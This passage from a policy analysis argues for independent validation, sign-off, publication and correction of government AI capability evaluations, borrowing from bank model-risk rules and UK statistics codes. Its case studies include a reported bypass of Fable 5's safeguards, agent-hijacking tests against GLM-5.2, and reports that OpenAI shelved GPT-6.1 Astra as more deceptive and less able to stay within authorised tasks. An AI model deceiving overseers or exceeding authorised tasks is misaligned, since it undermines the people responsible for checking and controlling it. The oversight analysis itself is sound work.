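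### Whether the practice transfers to evaluations

The case for borrowing independent validation from banks holds only if an evaluation, together with the inference drawn from it, is an analytical model in the relevant sense, can cause harm through error or misuse, and has builders who are badly placed to find its faults. The banks' checks must also be feasible for evaluations, and there must be people able to carry them out.

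Under SR 26-2, an analytical model is a complex method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. Dividing 26 successes by 200 attempts is simple arithmetic, which the definition excludes, but estimating a range for the success rate on all tasks of this kind from a sample of 40 relies on statistical theory. The step from a success rate to a claim about risk is often a written judgement with no number in it, so it would fall outside the definition. The analogy with bank models is therefore incomplete at the step that matters most to a minister. A department can still ask an outsider to challenge that judgement, but it can't rely on the banks' numerical tests to check it.

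The premises about harm and faults are easier to defend. The Federal Reserve points out that even when an analytical model is sound and its output accurate, model risk can be high if people misapply it. The West Coast rail competition failed partly for this reason. Zhu and colleagues found scoring flaws in agent tests already in wide use, which suggests that builders miss their own errors.

#### The objection from novelty

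Bank regulators' guidance can still be applied to evaluations of generative AI, even though it excludes generative AI as too new. The exclusion covers AI systems that banks use as tools, whereas the AI model in an evaluation is the object under study. The exclusion would matter more if a second AI model did the grading.

The objection is partly right. Methods for testing AI models change quickly, so a validator has few settled standards to check an evaluation against. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) quotes a report in which the OCC acknowledged a similar difficulty in banking, listing "validation challenges where industry approaches are evolving" among the problems of advanced AI. Still, a scoring script that rejects correct answers is wrong by any standard, and such errors are more likely when methods are new.

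#### The objection from missing outcomes

VaR backtesting works because a bank learns every day whether its losses exceeded its estimate. But there is no record of catastrophes caused by AI models to compare evaluations with.

Banks also have to estimate risks too rare to test directly. International rules set capital at a level that should cover credit losses in all but one year in a thousand, and no bank has a thousand years of comparable data. Banks instead test the parts of the calculation that they can check against frequent outcomes, such as the predicted share of borrowers who will default this year. This exposes bad inputs, but leaves the estimate for the extreme year partly untested. Evaluators could similarly test their claims about what an AI model can do, even though they can't test claims about how likely a disaster is.

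#### Using a developer's evaluation

SR 26-2 applies its principles even to analytical models that banks buy from outside, often without the code or data. A bank should understand the product's design and the data behind it, have someone inside or outside the bank validate it, and keep comparing its output with real results. A department that relies on a developer's published score is in a similar position, except that it is not a customer and can't threaten to buy elsewhere. If the developer won't show how it reached the score, the department can at least restrict how officials use the score.

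### What evaluators could test against outcomes

Later test results are the most promising outcomes to collect because they arrive often. The STREAM reporting standard already gives credit for forecasts of near-term performance, but it doesn't require anyone to check afterwards whether they were right. An institute could record a forecast with every evaluation, such as a range that should contain the result of the next, larger test 90% of the time.

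In the running example, the department has ordered a second round of testing within eight weeks. If that round has 150 new tasks of the same kind, and the same version of the AI model attempts each one five times, the result should fall between about 5% and 21% with 90% probability. This interval allows for chance variation in both rounds. A second result of 28% would count as an exception and suggest that the first set of tasks was unusually hard, that elicitation had improved, or that the interval was too narrow.

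One exception shows little, but 20 such forecasts begin to be informative. An institute whose 90% ranges are accurate will miss twice on average. Borrowing the Basel colours, it might set zones like these:

| Zone | Misses in 20 forecasts | Chance if ranges are accurate (10% miss) | Chance if overconfident (25% miss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 95.7% | 41.5% |
| Yellow | 5–6 | 4.1% | 37.1% |
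| Red | 7 or more | 0.2% | 21.4% |

With 20 forecasts instead of 250, only serious overconfidence will show up reliably. The calculation also assumes that the misses are independent, which they won't be if ten of the forecasts use the same tasks or prompts. One bad assumption could then cause all ten to miss, so a red result would justify investigating but not judging the analysts.

Capabilities that turn up after a "not present" verdict are closer to what officials care about. The institute would keep a list of every such verdict and, some months later, have another team retest a random sample of those AI models with better tools. Random selection matters because people otherwise retest only the AI models they already suspect, and errors in the other verdicts go unnoticed. The second team would also have to distinguish errors in the original verdict from the effects of changed conditions,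 such as a larger computing budget.

If the second team overturns 2 of 20 verdicts, the estimated error rate is 10%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 3% to 30%. That range would be too wide to rank institutes by reliability, but it would be enough to disprove a claim that rule-outs are almost never wrong. Open-weight models are the easiest place to start because their old versions stay available.

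Incidents after release give the weakest evidence. One confirmed attack in which an AI model did what the evaluators had said it could not do would overturn their verdict. A year with no recorded attacks is much weaker evidence that they were right, because safeguards may have worked, few people may have tried, or investigators may not have traced an attack to the model. If ten serious misuses occurred and investigators had a 10% chance of tracing each one, there would be a 35% chance that they traced none.

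### An inventory of evaluations and their risk tiers

An inventory shows model risk across an organisation. Under SR 26-2, banks should consider aggregate risk, which arises when several analytical models share data, assumptions or methods, so that one fault affects them all. Evaluators often reuse scoring scripts and agent tools. If the institute in the running example finds that its script rejects correct answers because of a stray space, it needs to know at once which other results came from that script and which decisions relied on them.

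The records described earlier, such as transcripts and code, let someone check a single result. An inventory entry is much shorter and points to them:

| Field | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of the institute's cyber team |
| Approved use | Release decision for the tested version of the AI model |
| Uses not approved | Claims about later versions, or about attacks that depend on deceiving people |
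| Result | 13%, with a 95% interval of 4.4% to 21.6%; release condition not met |
| Risk tier | High |
| Shared parts | Scoring script and agent tools, also used in three other evaluations |
| Independent validation | Name of the outside assurer, date, findings and unresolved problems |
| Forecast on record | Second round of 150 tasks to fall between 5% and 21% |
| Review due | After eight weeks, or sooner if the AI model changes or the free tools improve |

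Listing "uses not approved" guards against the most common misuse, which is applying an old percentage to a new question. The inventory serves a different purpose from the British government's public lists of business-critical analytical models, because it would also include minor evaluations and could remain confidential.

Banks sort the entries into tiers. Under SR 26-2, an analytical model's materiality combines its exposure (how much its output affects business decisions) with its purpose. Banks then consider materiality together with the inherent risk from complexity, assumptions and poor data. Even an immaterial analytical model stays on the list because people may later use it for something important, as can happen with a background trend figure on AI capabilities.

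### AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed a scale for outside audits of AI developers. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit can give:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly assess a particular system. The paper recommends this level for frontier AI in general.
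- AAL-2 involves more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

Risk tiers and AALs answer different questions. A tier depends on how much harm a wrong result could do, so it determines how much checking an evaluation needs, while an AAL describes how much checking an audit has provided. A department could use the two together, as in this possible scheme:

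| Tier | Independent validation before use | While the result is in use | Outside audit to seek if the evidence is the developer's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | A colleague of the analyst recomputes the result | Yearly check on who uses it and for what | None |
| Medium | A subject expert outside the team reviews design and result | Review every six months and after each major new AI model | AAL-1 |
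| High | An outside body reviews the design, the transcripts and the claim about risk | Continuous monitoring, a recorded forecast and a later retest | AAL-2 |

The last column can't replace the others. An AAL-2 audit could confirm that a developer ran its tests honestly without checking the sentence an official wrote about them. Conversely, the outside assurer in the running example has the kind of access to transcripts that AAL-2 would require, but looks at only one evaluation and doesn't learn whether the developer protects its AI model from theft.

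Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to state the assumptions they depend on and to lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. Bank guidance has nothing this strict. Automatic expiry suits AI models because developers may update them within days of an audit. The "review due" field in the inventory could serve as the trigger.

### Who would do the validating

The shortage of qualified people is the hardest objection to answer. Brundage and colleagues list expanding the pool of audit providers quickly without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges. A validator of the cyber evaluation would need to understand network intrusion, agent tools and clustered statistics, and might also need a security clearance. Many people with these skills work for developers, the institutes, or the few evaluators that already test the developers' models.

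The paper suggests subcontracting or forming consortia where no single organisation has all the necessary expertise. It also proposes an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States. To protect independence, auditors would disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe cooling-off periods when moving between auditing and industry. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that might gain from a larger audit market, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. That is a reason for governments to get advice on costs from elsewhere, though it doesn't make the proposals wrong.

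Some of these safeguards make the shortage worse. A two-year cooling-off period would exclude a specialist who left a developer last year and knows where its tests are weak. A department could let that person advise on technical questions while someone with no ties to the developer decides what to report. It could also reserve validators for high-tier evaluations, as the tiers allow. If it paid them itself, their income wouldn't depend on the company whose figures they check.

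Some independent validation can be done without rare skills. A statistician with no background in hacking can notice that an analyst treated 200 attempts at 40 tasks as independent, and a software engineer can test a scoring script with known right and wrong answers. The scarce specialists are needed mainly to judge whether the tasks resemble real attacks. If none is available before a decision, SR 26-2 offers a fallback. When a bank urgently needs to use an analytical model before independent validation is complete, it should tell the people relying on the results about the limitations and consider restricting how they use the model.

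## Sign-off, publication and correction

When the outside assurer has finished with the cyber evaluation, the department has a result, a list of checks and probably a few unresolved objections. Under the AQuA Book, the approver then has to decide whether this is enough to rely on. In the running example, the approver is the department's senior analyst.

### What the approver does

The Government Analysis Function requires an approver to review the assurance evidence, follow the organisation's sign-off procedure, and be confident that the analysis meets its design, is good enough and is properly documented. The approver should also challenge the analysts and give them evidence of the approval, such as the minutes of the board that agreed it.

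The senior analyst who approves the result doesn't have to repeat the assurer's work. The approver could compare the result with the signed specification, read the log of later changes, and ask about every finding the analyst rejected. The approver could also ask why the report doesn't use the narrower interval for these 40 tasks alone, and the analyst could answer by pointing to the specification.

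The approver does not have to be an expert in hacking. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* advises departments never to skimp on lay oversight of sophisticated analytical models, because experts who concentrate on the technical complexities can overlook flaws.

Approval is always for a stated use. The senior analyst might accept the 13% as one input to a warning but refuse it as the sole basis for withdrawing an AI model. If the evidence is not good enough, the work goes back to the analyst. Otherwise, the commissioner accepts the analysis and should then use it only as specified and within the limits the analyst described.

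### Approving the analysis and taking the decision

In the running example, the senior analyst approves a result that fails the release condition, and the director then restricts the AI model. Suppose the minister prefers general release, perhaps because hospitals want the model's help finding flaws in their own systems. The minister could set aside the department's rule without undoing the approval of the analysis. Officials should not ask the senior analyst to reconsider the interval so that the papers match the decision.

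If the senior analyst refused to approve the analysis, the minister could still restrict the AI model as a precaution, but the advice would have to state that the analysis had not passed its checks.

The approver should also read the advice itself. In the West Coast rail competition, the minister approved an award based on a paper that misdescribed how officials had set the loans. The Government Analysis Function wants departments to quality-assure how they communicate results as well as the results themselves.

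### Who is personally accountable

The AQuA Book sets no penalty for an approver who signs carelessly. British government and banking have stronger forms of personal accountability:

| Person | Answers for | Answers to | What gives the role force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting officer | Public money, and oversight of how analytical models are used and checked | Parliament | Can require a minister to overrule them in writing |
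| Head of profession for statistics | Methods, content and timing of official statistics | The statistics system, including its regulator | Ministers have no say over these matters |
| Senior manager at a bank | The bank's framework for model risk | Financial regulators | Regulators can act against the individual |

An accounting officer who relies on another public body's expertise can ask that body for written assurance that the analysis is robust, but HM Treasury leaves the final judgement to the officer personally. If the department and the institute in the running example had different accounting officers, the department's officer could ask the institute for this assurance but would remain responsible for the judgement.

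The accounting officer must also test proposals against four standards: regularity (legal and parliamentary authority), propriety, value for money and feasibility. If a proposal fails and the minister still wants to proceed, the officer must ask for a formal written direction, which does not make an unlawful action lawful. The officer then carries out the direction, promptly sends the papers to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee and the head of the National Audit Office, and publishes the direction unless the public interest requires confidentiality.

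These standards concern public resources, so a minister who allowed a release that broke the department's own test rule would not necessarily have to issue a formal direction. A department could still copy the mechanism by requiring the minister to give the instruction in writing, with reasons, and officials to file it with the evaluation.

Heads of profession for statistics can refer worries about independence to the National Statistician, and they should promptly tell the regulator about serious concerns over compliance. An analyst at an AI institute who thinks a minister is misusing a result has no obvious equivalent route unless the department's statisticians take up the matter.

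Bank rules place the most responsibility on individuals. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Overview of the principles* tells banks to make a suitable senior manager responsible for the model risk framework and to record this in that person's Statement of Responsibilities. Under the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility*, regulators can act against a senior manager if the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in that person's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps, so a bad estimate alone would not be grounds for action.

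Two details of the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2018), which the regulator has since updated, would be useful for AI evaluations. First, two managers may share a prescribed responsibility but may not split it, so each is accountable for all of it. Second, in the paper's example of executives who win a board's approval for risky lending by giving it misleading information, the regulator would look first at the executives. By the same reasoning, a minister who approved a release based on a false summary would be less exposed than the officials who wrote it.

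The regime dates from 2016, and regulators are now trimming it. In its *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), the Prudential Regulation Authority made modest changes in April and promised to consult on larger ones, including requiring approval before appointment for fewer roles. The regulator still says the regime is widely regarded as having made financial firms safer, though it is judging a regime it runs. Personal liability can also make people reluctant to sign anything uncertain, which would be a problem for AI evaluations.

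### Who signs inside the developers

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on an AI model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A safety committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has given the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy added outside review of its risk reports in some circumstances. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework is less specific about who decides. When an AI model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, an appropriate internal governance body must judge the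 safety case adequate before release.

None of the three frameworks requires anyone independent of the company to agree to a release. Anthropic's outside reviewers can criticise a report but cannot veto a release. OpenAI's board committee is separate from management but still part of OpenAI. The frameworks are therefore weak on the AQuA Book's separation between approving an analysis and acting on it.

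Internal sign-off can nevertheless change the conditions of a model's release. In August 2026, OpenAI tested an AI model called Astra and could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September, after further evaluations, that Astra did meet the critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that the company released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections.

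On 28 September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine how an AI model tends to behave. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

This is strong evidence that OpenAI's internal tests can work to its disadvantage. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result, so if it had wrongly passed GPT-6.1, outsiders would have seen an ordinary release. A government that wanted more assurance could ask the developer to name separately who approved the analysis and who approved the release, and to disclose any objections either of them overruled.

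### An assurance statement for the running example

The Government Analysis Function does not prescribe a format for the assurance statement. The version below covers the usual checks and limitations, adds dissent, permitted uses and an expiry date, and should fit on one page.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the release version, with safeguards off and a fixed computing budget, succeed in a single attempt at cyber tasks of this kind? |
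| Result | 26 successes in 200 attempts (13%). The 95% interval is 4.4% to 21.6%, allowing for repeated attempts at the same 40 tasks. The release condition, an upper end below 20%, is not met. |
| Checks done | The assurer recomputed the score from the transcripts, read all 26 passes and 30 of the 174 failures, and confirmed that a known solution passes every task. With ten times the budget, the AI model solved 2 of 10 tasks that it had never solved before. |
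| Checks not done | No outside team wrote new tasks. Nobody tested reworded prompts or a defended network. |
| Limits | The tasks leave out attacks that depend on deceiving people. Attackers with larger budgets would probably succeed more often. The test does not measure the strength of the safeguards. |
| Dissent | The assurer thinks the fixed budget is too low for a well-funded attacker; the analyst disagrees. The developer argues that the narrower interval for these 40 tasks should apply; the approver rejected this because the specification asks about tasks of this kind. |
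| Permitted uses | The release decision for the tested version |
| Uses not permitted | Claims about later versions, about deception, or that the true rate is above 20% |
| Expires | Eight weeks after sign-off, or earlier if the AI model changes, the free tools that attackers use improve markedly, or someone finds a fault in the scoring |
| Signed | By name: the director (commissioner), the head of the institute's cyber team (analyst), the outside specialist (assurer) and the department's senior analyst (approver) |

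Officials will probably want to delete the dissent entry more than any other, because critics can quote it. It is also the quickest way for a minister to learn which judgements could have gone the other way. The two objections here point in opposite directions, and neither would turn the result into a clear pass under the signed specification.

The "checks not done" entry should be just as specific. For example, it could state that no outside team wrote new tasks, so that readers know what to ask for in the second round. "Further work could strengthen these findings" is too vague because it would be true of any evaluation.

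### Publication under the statistics code

Someone could still hold back an unwelcome result after sign-off. Britain's code for official statistics, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Code of Practice for Statistics*, is meant to prevent this. The latest edition, 3.0, came out on 30 October 2025.

UK AISI does not present its evaluation results as official statistics, so the code's detailed standards for statistics producers don't govern them in practice. However, the new edition contains standards for the public use of "statistics, data and wider analysis", which cover research and economic modelling by public bodies. If a minister quotes the 13% in a speech, the department should publish the analysis behind it beforehand or at the same time. If the minister has already quoted an unpublished figure, the department should publish the analysis as soon as possible, ideally the same day.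 The regulator does not control the content of such research but may investigate how public bodies use it.

The regulator calls this approach "intelligent transparency". Civil Service World's *Statistics regulator calls for greater transparency in government comms* reports that the regulator reviewed 16 departments and the three devolved governments in 2025 and found "good progress" in ministerial departments.

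An institute could also adopt the stricter rules for official statistics voluntarily. In the running example, they might work like this:

| Rule for official statistics | How the institute could apply it |
|---|---|
| Announce releases in advance, with a specific date four weeks ahead where possible | Announce in week one that the result will appear in week six, whatever it is |
| Publish at a standard time, usually 9.30am, and keep ministerial statements out of the release | Publish the result first, and the minister's decision in a separate document |
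| Restrict early access and keep a list of who has it | Let named developer staff check facts and repair flaws, with no right to edit the conclusions |
| Explain strengths, limitations and uncertainty prominently | Put the interval and the caveat about computing budgets beside the 13% |
| Let the head of profession, not ministers, decide methods, content and timing | Give a senior analyst with no stake in the release the final say on what to publish and when |

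The first rule is the most useful against burying bad news, because a missed date is visible. It is also the hardest to follow for AI evaluations. The assessment of Kimi K3, for example, took one week, which left no room for four weeks' notice. A standing promise to publish within a fixed number of days of each test would serve much the same purpose. The institute could postpone publication if the developer needs time to repair a dangerous flaw. Under the code's approach, the senior analyst would then have to agree to the new date and explain the reason publicly as far as security allows.

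Some results are too sensitive to publish in full. ISED suggests deciding separately how much to disclose to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer, who may need details of a vulnerability to fix it. The permitted uses and expiry date can appear in all three versions.

#### Statistics still in development

Producers who are testing a new statistic with users can label it "official statistics in development", a term that replaced "experimental statistics" in 2023. The label has strict conditions, which AI evaluation results would also have to meet. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Official Statistics in Development*, the figures must already be a meaningful measure of their subject and good enough to use. The producer should also publish a plan with a time frame.

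The producer can end the development by dropping the label or stopping publication, or continue it if it needs more evidence. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Deciding when to stop using the label* adds that producers should not use the label indefinitely or as a sign of poor quality.

An institute could reasonably use a similar label for a regular series of cyber success rates while it expands the test from 40 tasks to 150. But the label would not excuse tasks that don't resemble real attacks, because a test made up of them does not yet meaningfully measure the danger.

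### The list of business-critical analytical models

Departments and their arm's length bodies should publish a list of their business-critical analytical models at least once a year. Each organisation sets its own threshold for what counts as critical, in line with its risk framework and with the agreement of its director of analysis. Each entry gives the analytical model's name and purpose and links to any published material.

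The list should be complete unless the director of analysis agrees to an exclusion and someone documents the reason. Accepted reasons include national security, commercial interests, policy still under development and other exemptions under freedom of information law. The Government Analysis Function also allows an exclusion when knowing about the analytical model might change people's behaviour. This could apply to an evaluation if a developer might train its AI model to pass it.

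If the inference from the 40 tasks regularly determined which AI models the public could use, it would probably qualify as business critical. The exemptions would justify hiding the tasks but give much less reason to hide the entry. An attacker would learn almost nothing from "Cyber capability test, used for decisions on the release of AI models". A department that wanted to leave out this line would need a specific reason, such as a secret programme whose existence the entry would reveal.

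### American rules on information quality

In the United States, the main rules come from the Information Quality Act, a provision in a spending law passed in 2000. It directed the White House's Office of Management and Budget to write guidelines. These were published in 2002 and define quality as utility, objectivity and integrity. Agencies then wrote their own versions.

The guidelines set a higher standard for "influential" information, meaning information likely to have a clear and substantial effect on important public policies or private decisions. Agencies must disclose enough about their data and methods for qualified outsiders to reproduce the analysis. Where confidentiality prevents this, they must apply especially rigorous robustness checks and disclose them. This suits a secret cyber test, because NIST could withhold the 40 tasks but would have to describe how it checked the result.

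People affected by information an agency publishes can ask the agency to correct it, and can appeal if it refuses. A developer that thought CAISI had understated its AI model's performance could presumably use this procedure. In 2019 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to respond within 120 days, by which time the developer may have replaced the model.

The right to seek correction is also limited. In *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006), a federal appeals court held that the Information Quality Act gives nobody a legal right to accurate information, so a developer whose appeal fails has little prospect of winning in court. The guidelines cover only what an agency disseminates to the public, so they don't apply to a confidential result that CAISI passes to another part of the government, even if it leads to a restriction.

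President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science* (May 2025) added broader principles, including that federal science should be reproducible, transparent, open about error and uncertainty, built around falsifiable hypotheses, subject to unbiased peer review and free of conflicts of interest. Setting a decision threshold before the test fits the falsifiability principle fairly well. Under the order, agencies must also publish the data and analytical models behind influential findings where the law allows, which is harder to reconcile with keeping test questions out of training data.

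Many scientists objected to how the government would enforce the order, because it makes senior appointees chosen by agency heads responsible for handling alleged violations. British statistics rules aim to keep such judgements away from politicians. An American evaluator could follow all the order's scientific principles and still face political pressure over whether a published result needs correcting.

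### When a result should lapse

The Government Analysis Function suggests either reviewing an analysis regularly or setting a "sunset date" after which nobody should use it. People should stop using an AI evaluation result before that date if, for example, a new version of the model comes out, safeguards weaken, test questions leak, the scoring script turns out to have a fault, or elicitation gets much better.

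Low scores go out of date faster than high ones. The tested version will keep any ability it has shown, but it may later succeed at tasks it failed, because attackers' tools and prompts keep improving.

The 20% threshold can also go out of date, because the free tools it was based on keep improving. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones, so even if the model had passed, the department should have reviewed the comparison within about four months.

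A restriction should not end automatically when the result behind it expires, because a developer could then escape it by delaying the second test, but it should not last indefinitely either. In the running example, the department would have to make a new decision after eight weeks and explain it, whether or not the new result had arrived. The old result should stay in the archive, marked as expired, so that people can see what the first decision relied on.

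### Correcting published results

Under the British statistics code, producers should release corrections as soon as possible and be clear about the nature and scale of the change. AI evaluators have begun to publish corrections too. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) revised the model's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation. The entry in the model report's change log gives the date and cause of the change but not its scale, so it meets only part of the code's standard.

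On the same day, OpenAI noted that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it added GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. OpenAI was changing its method rather than correcting an error. Statisticians handle such changes by recalculating old figures with the new method where they can, as OpenAI did for one AI model, so that readers don't mistake a change in the test for a change in what it measures.

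In March 2026, METR corrected its headline time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to about 12, after finding a mistake in how it fitted the curve used to produce the estimate. The change was small compared with the width of the estimate's uncertainty interval, but the first figure had already circulated widely.

A good correction also explains why the checks missed the error. When the UK's Department for Education made a mistake in the 2024–25 school funding allocations, it investigated both the error and why quality assurance had missed it. It then commissioned and published an independent review, which praised the team for taking responsibility.

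Suppose the institute in the running example discovers only after publication that its script rejected 16 correct answers. It should publish the old and new counts and say that the correction raises the observed rate from 13% to 21%. The restriction would remain in place, but the institute could no longer say that the AI model was "highly unlikely" to exceed the threshold. It would also have to alert users of the other evaluations that shared the script, and find out why a sample of 30 failures had not exposed the fault.

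## Three government uses of evaluation results checked against the procedure

The department in the invented cyber evaluation could name who checked its result and when the result would lapse. Real cases have less complete records. In June 2026 the US government forced two AI models off the market within a day of hearing about a way to bypass their safeguards. CAISI has published a series of assessments of Chinese AI models since 2025, and in April 2026 UK AISI tested a model that its developer considered too powerful for general release. Of the bodies involved, only UK AISI has to follow the AQuA Book. Officials may have made checks they never published, so a gap in the public record doesn't prove that anyone skipped a step.

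### The export-control directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep both from all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both for everyone.

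The evidence had reached the government less than a day earlier. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials on Thursday night about a report in which its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1pm that gave the company 90 minutes to comply because of a "national security threat", without further details. The formal letter arrived at 5.21pm.

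The government has defended the directive as its own judgement of the risk. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks", as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. His answer does not establish whether CAISI had tested the reported bypass before the letter went out.

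Kessler also testified that no interagency review was necessary. The department had used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs an export licence and doesn't require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. An administration official told Axios that other AI models did not pose the same threat because they fell below the bar Mythos had set. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained that Anthropic had dismissed the problem instead of fixing it or pausing access.

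Anthropic disputed the basis for the order the same day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the letter gave no specific details and that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. Anthropic had since reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the directive, and it argued that the vulnerabilities in the report were minor, already known, and within the ability of other public AI models to find. Anthropic later reported that at least eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents.

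#### What the evidence could support

A single success is enough to show that someone can get past a safeguard, so Amazon's report could establish that much by itself. The case for withdrawing the model also depended on the claim that the bypass gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Testing that claim requires a baseline. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the answer, provided one through its retests, but only for the examples in Amazon's report. A comparison on easy examples would not reveal whether a more skilled user of the same bypass could have got Fable 5 to do things that weaker AI models can't.

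A better test would use tasks that Mythos 5 can solve and weaker AI models can't, and count how many Fable 5 solves with the bypass. If Fable 5 solves hardly any, the safeguards still block most of the abilities that weaker models lack. Officials would have to decide beforehand how many solved tasks would justify a withdrawal, and run the same test on rival models with comparable abilities.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked about much of this on 18 June. In their letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they put twelve questions and requested a reply by 26 June. The main ones were:

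- Which technical evaluations and red-team reports lay behind the decision, and who helped prepare them?
- Do other public AI models have the same capability, and has the department tested all of them against the same standard?
- Did officials give the developer the facts, a chance to fix the problem and a request to act voluntarily before issuing the directive?
- What criteria would the department use to lift the restriction, and who would decide?
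- What was the factual basis for finding an unacceptable risk of "military intelligence end use", the legal ground that the members understood the department to have invoked?

The members also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process for controlling an emerging technology, and whether it planned to send other developers similar letters. They offered to meet in a classified setting if necessary, so secrecy alone would not have prevented an answer. When Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined the case in June, the government had not published the order, its reasons or its legal basis.

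#### How the restriction ended

The government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. Anthropic said the filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and also interrupts harmless requests more often, but it did not state how many cases it had tried. CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the controls were lifted, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*.

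Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think this of the old safeguards, that is hard to reconcile with the decision to restrict the model. But this account comes from the company whose model was restricted, and it includes no test results. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick's public explanation was that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. Outsiders can't check whether a model has met such a condition.

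A specification with a threshold and a comparison across AI models is the missing step most likely to have changed the decision. A finding that Fable 5 with the bypass did no more than its rivals would have removed the reason for singling it out. A large difference would have given the government a much stronger answer to Congress. Anthropic is now drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a bypass on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. The first criterion is the comparison missing from the public case for the directive. A government could adopt the scale, but it should set the threshold itself, because the companies drafting the scale would also be subject to it.

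### CAISI's assessments of Chinese AI models

CAISI's work on Chinese AI models comes partly from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for published evaluations of how far these models follow Communist Party talking points and censorship. NIST (2026) describes this work as "rapid-fire" evaluation. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI assessed at least five more Chinese models over the next year.

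The announcement of the first use was openly political. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption", and warned of possible risks to US national security. Adoption measures commercial success and isn't evidence that a model is safe or dangerous. CAISI's declared aims in the March 2026 presentation include supporting the adoption of American AI at home and abroad. An evaluator with that aim has reason to welcome poor results for foreign models, much as a developer has reason to welcome low scores on tests of its own model's dangers.

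#### The GLM-5.2 report

Readers can check more in the later reports. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the benchmarks, computing budgets and safeguard settings used to evaluate an open-weight AI model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. CAISI ran the model on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check the set-up. It also used Z.ai's suggested prompt on mathematics tests, where scores were 5–10% lower without it. For the capability tests, it switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models to reduce refusals.

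These choices make it hard to argue that CAISI deliberately got poor results from the Chinese model. CAISI also found that public attacks designed to hijack AI agents never succeeded against GLM-5.2, which seemed more resistant than other open-weight models.

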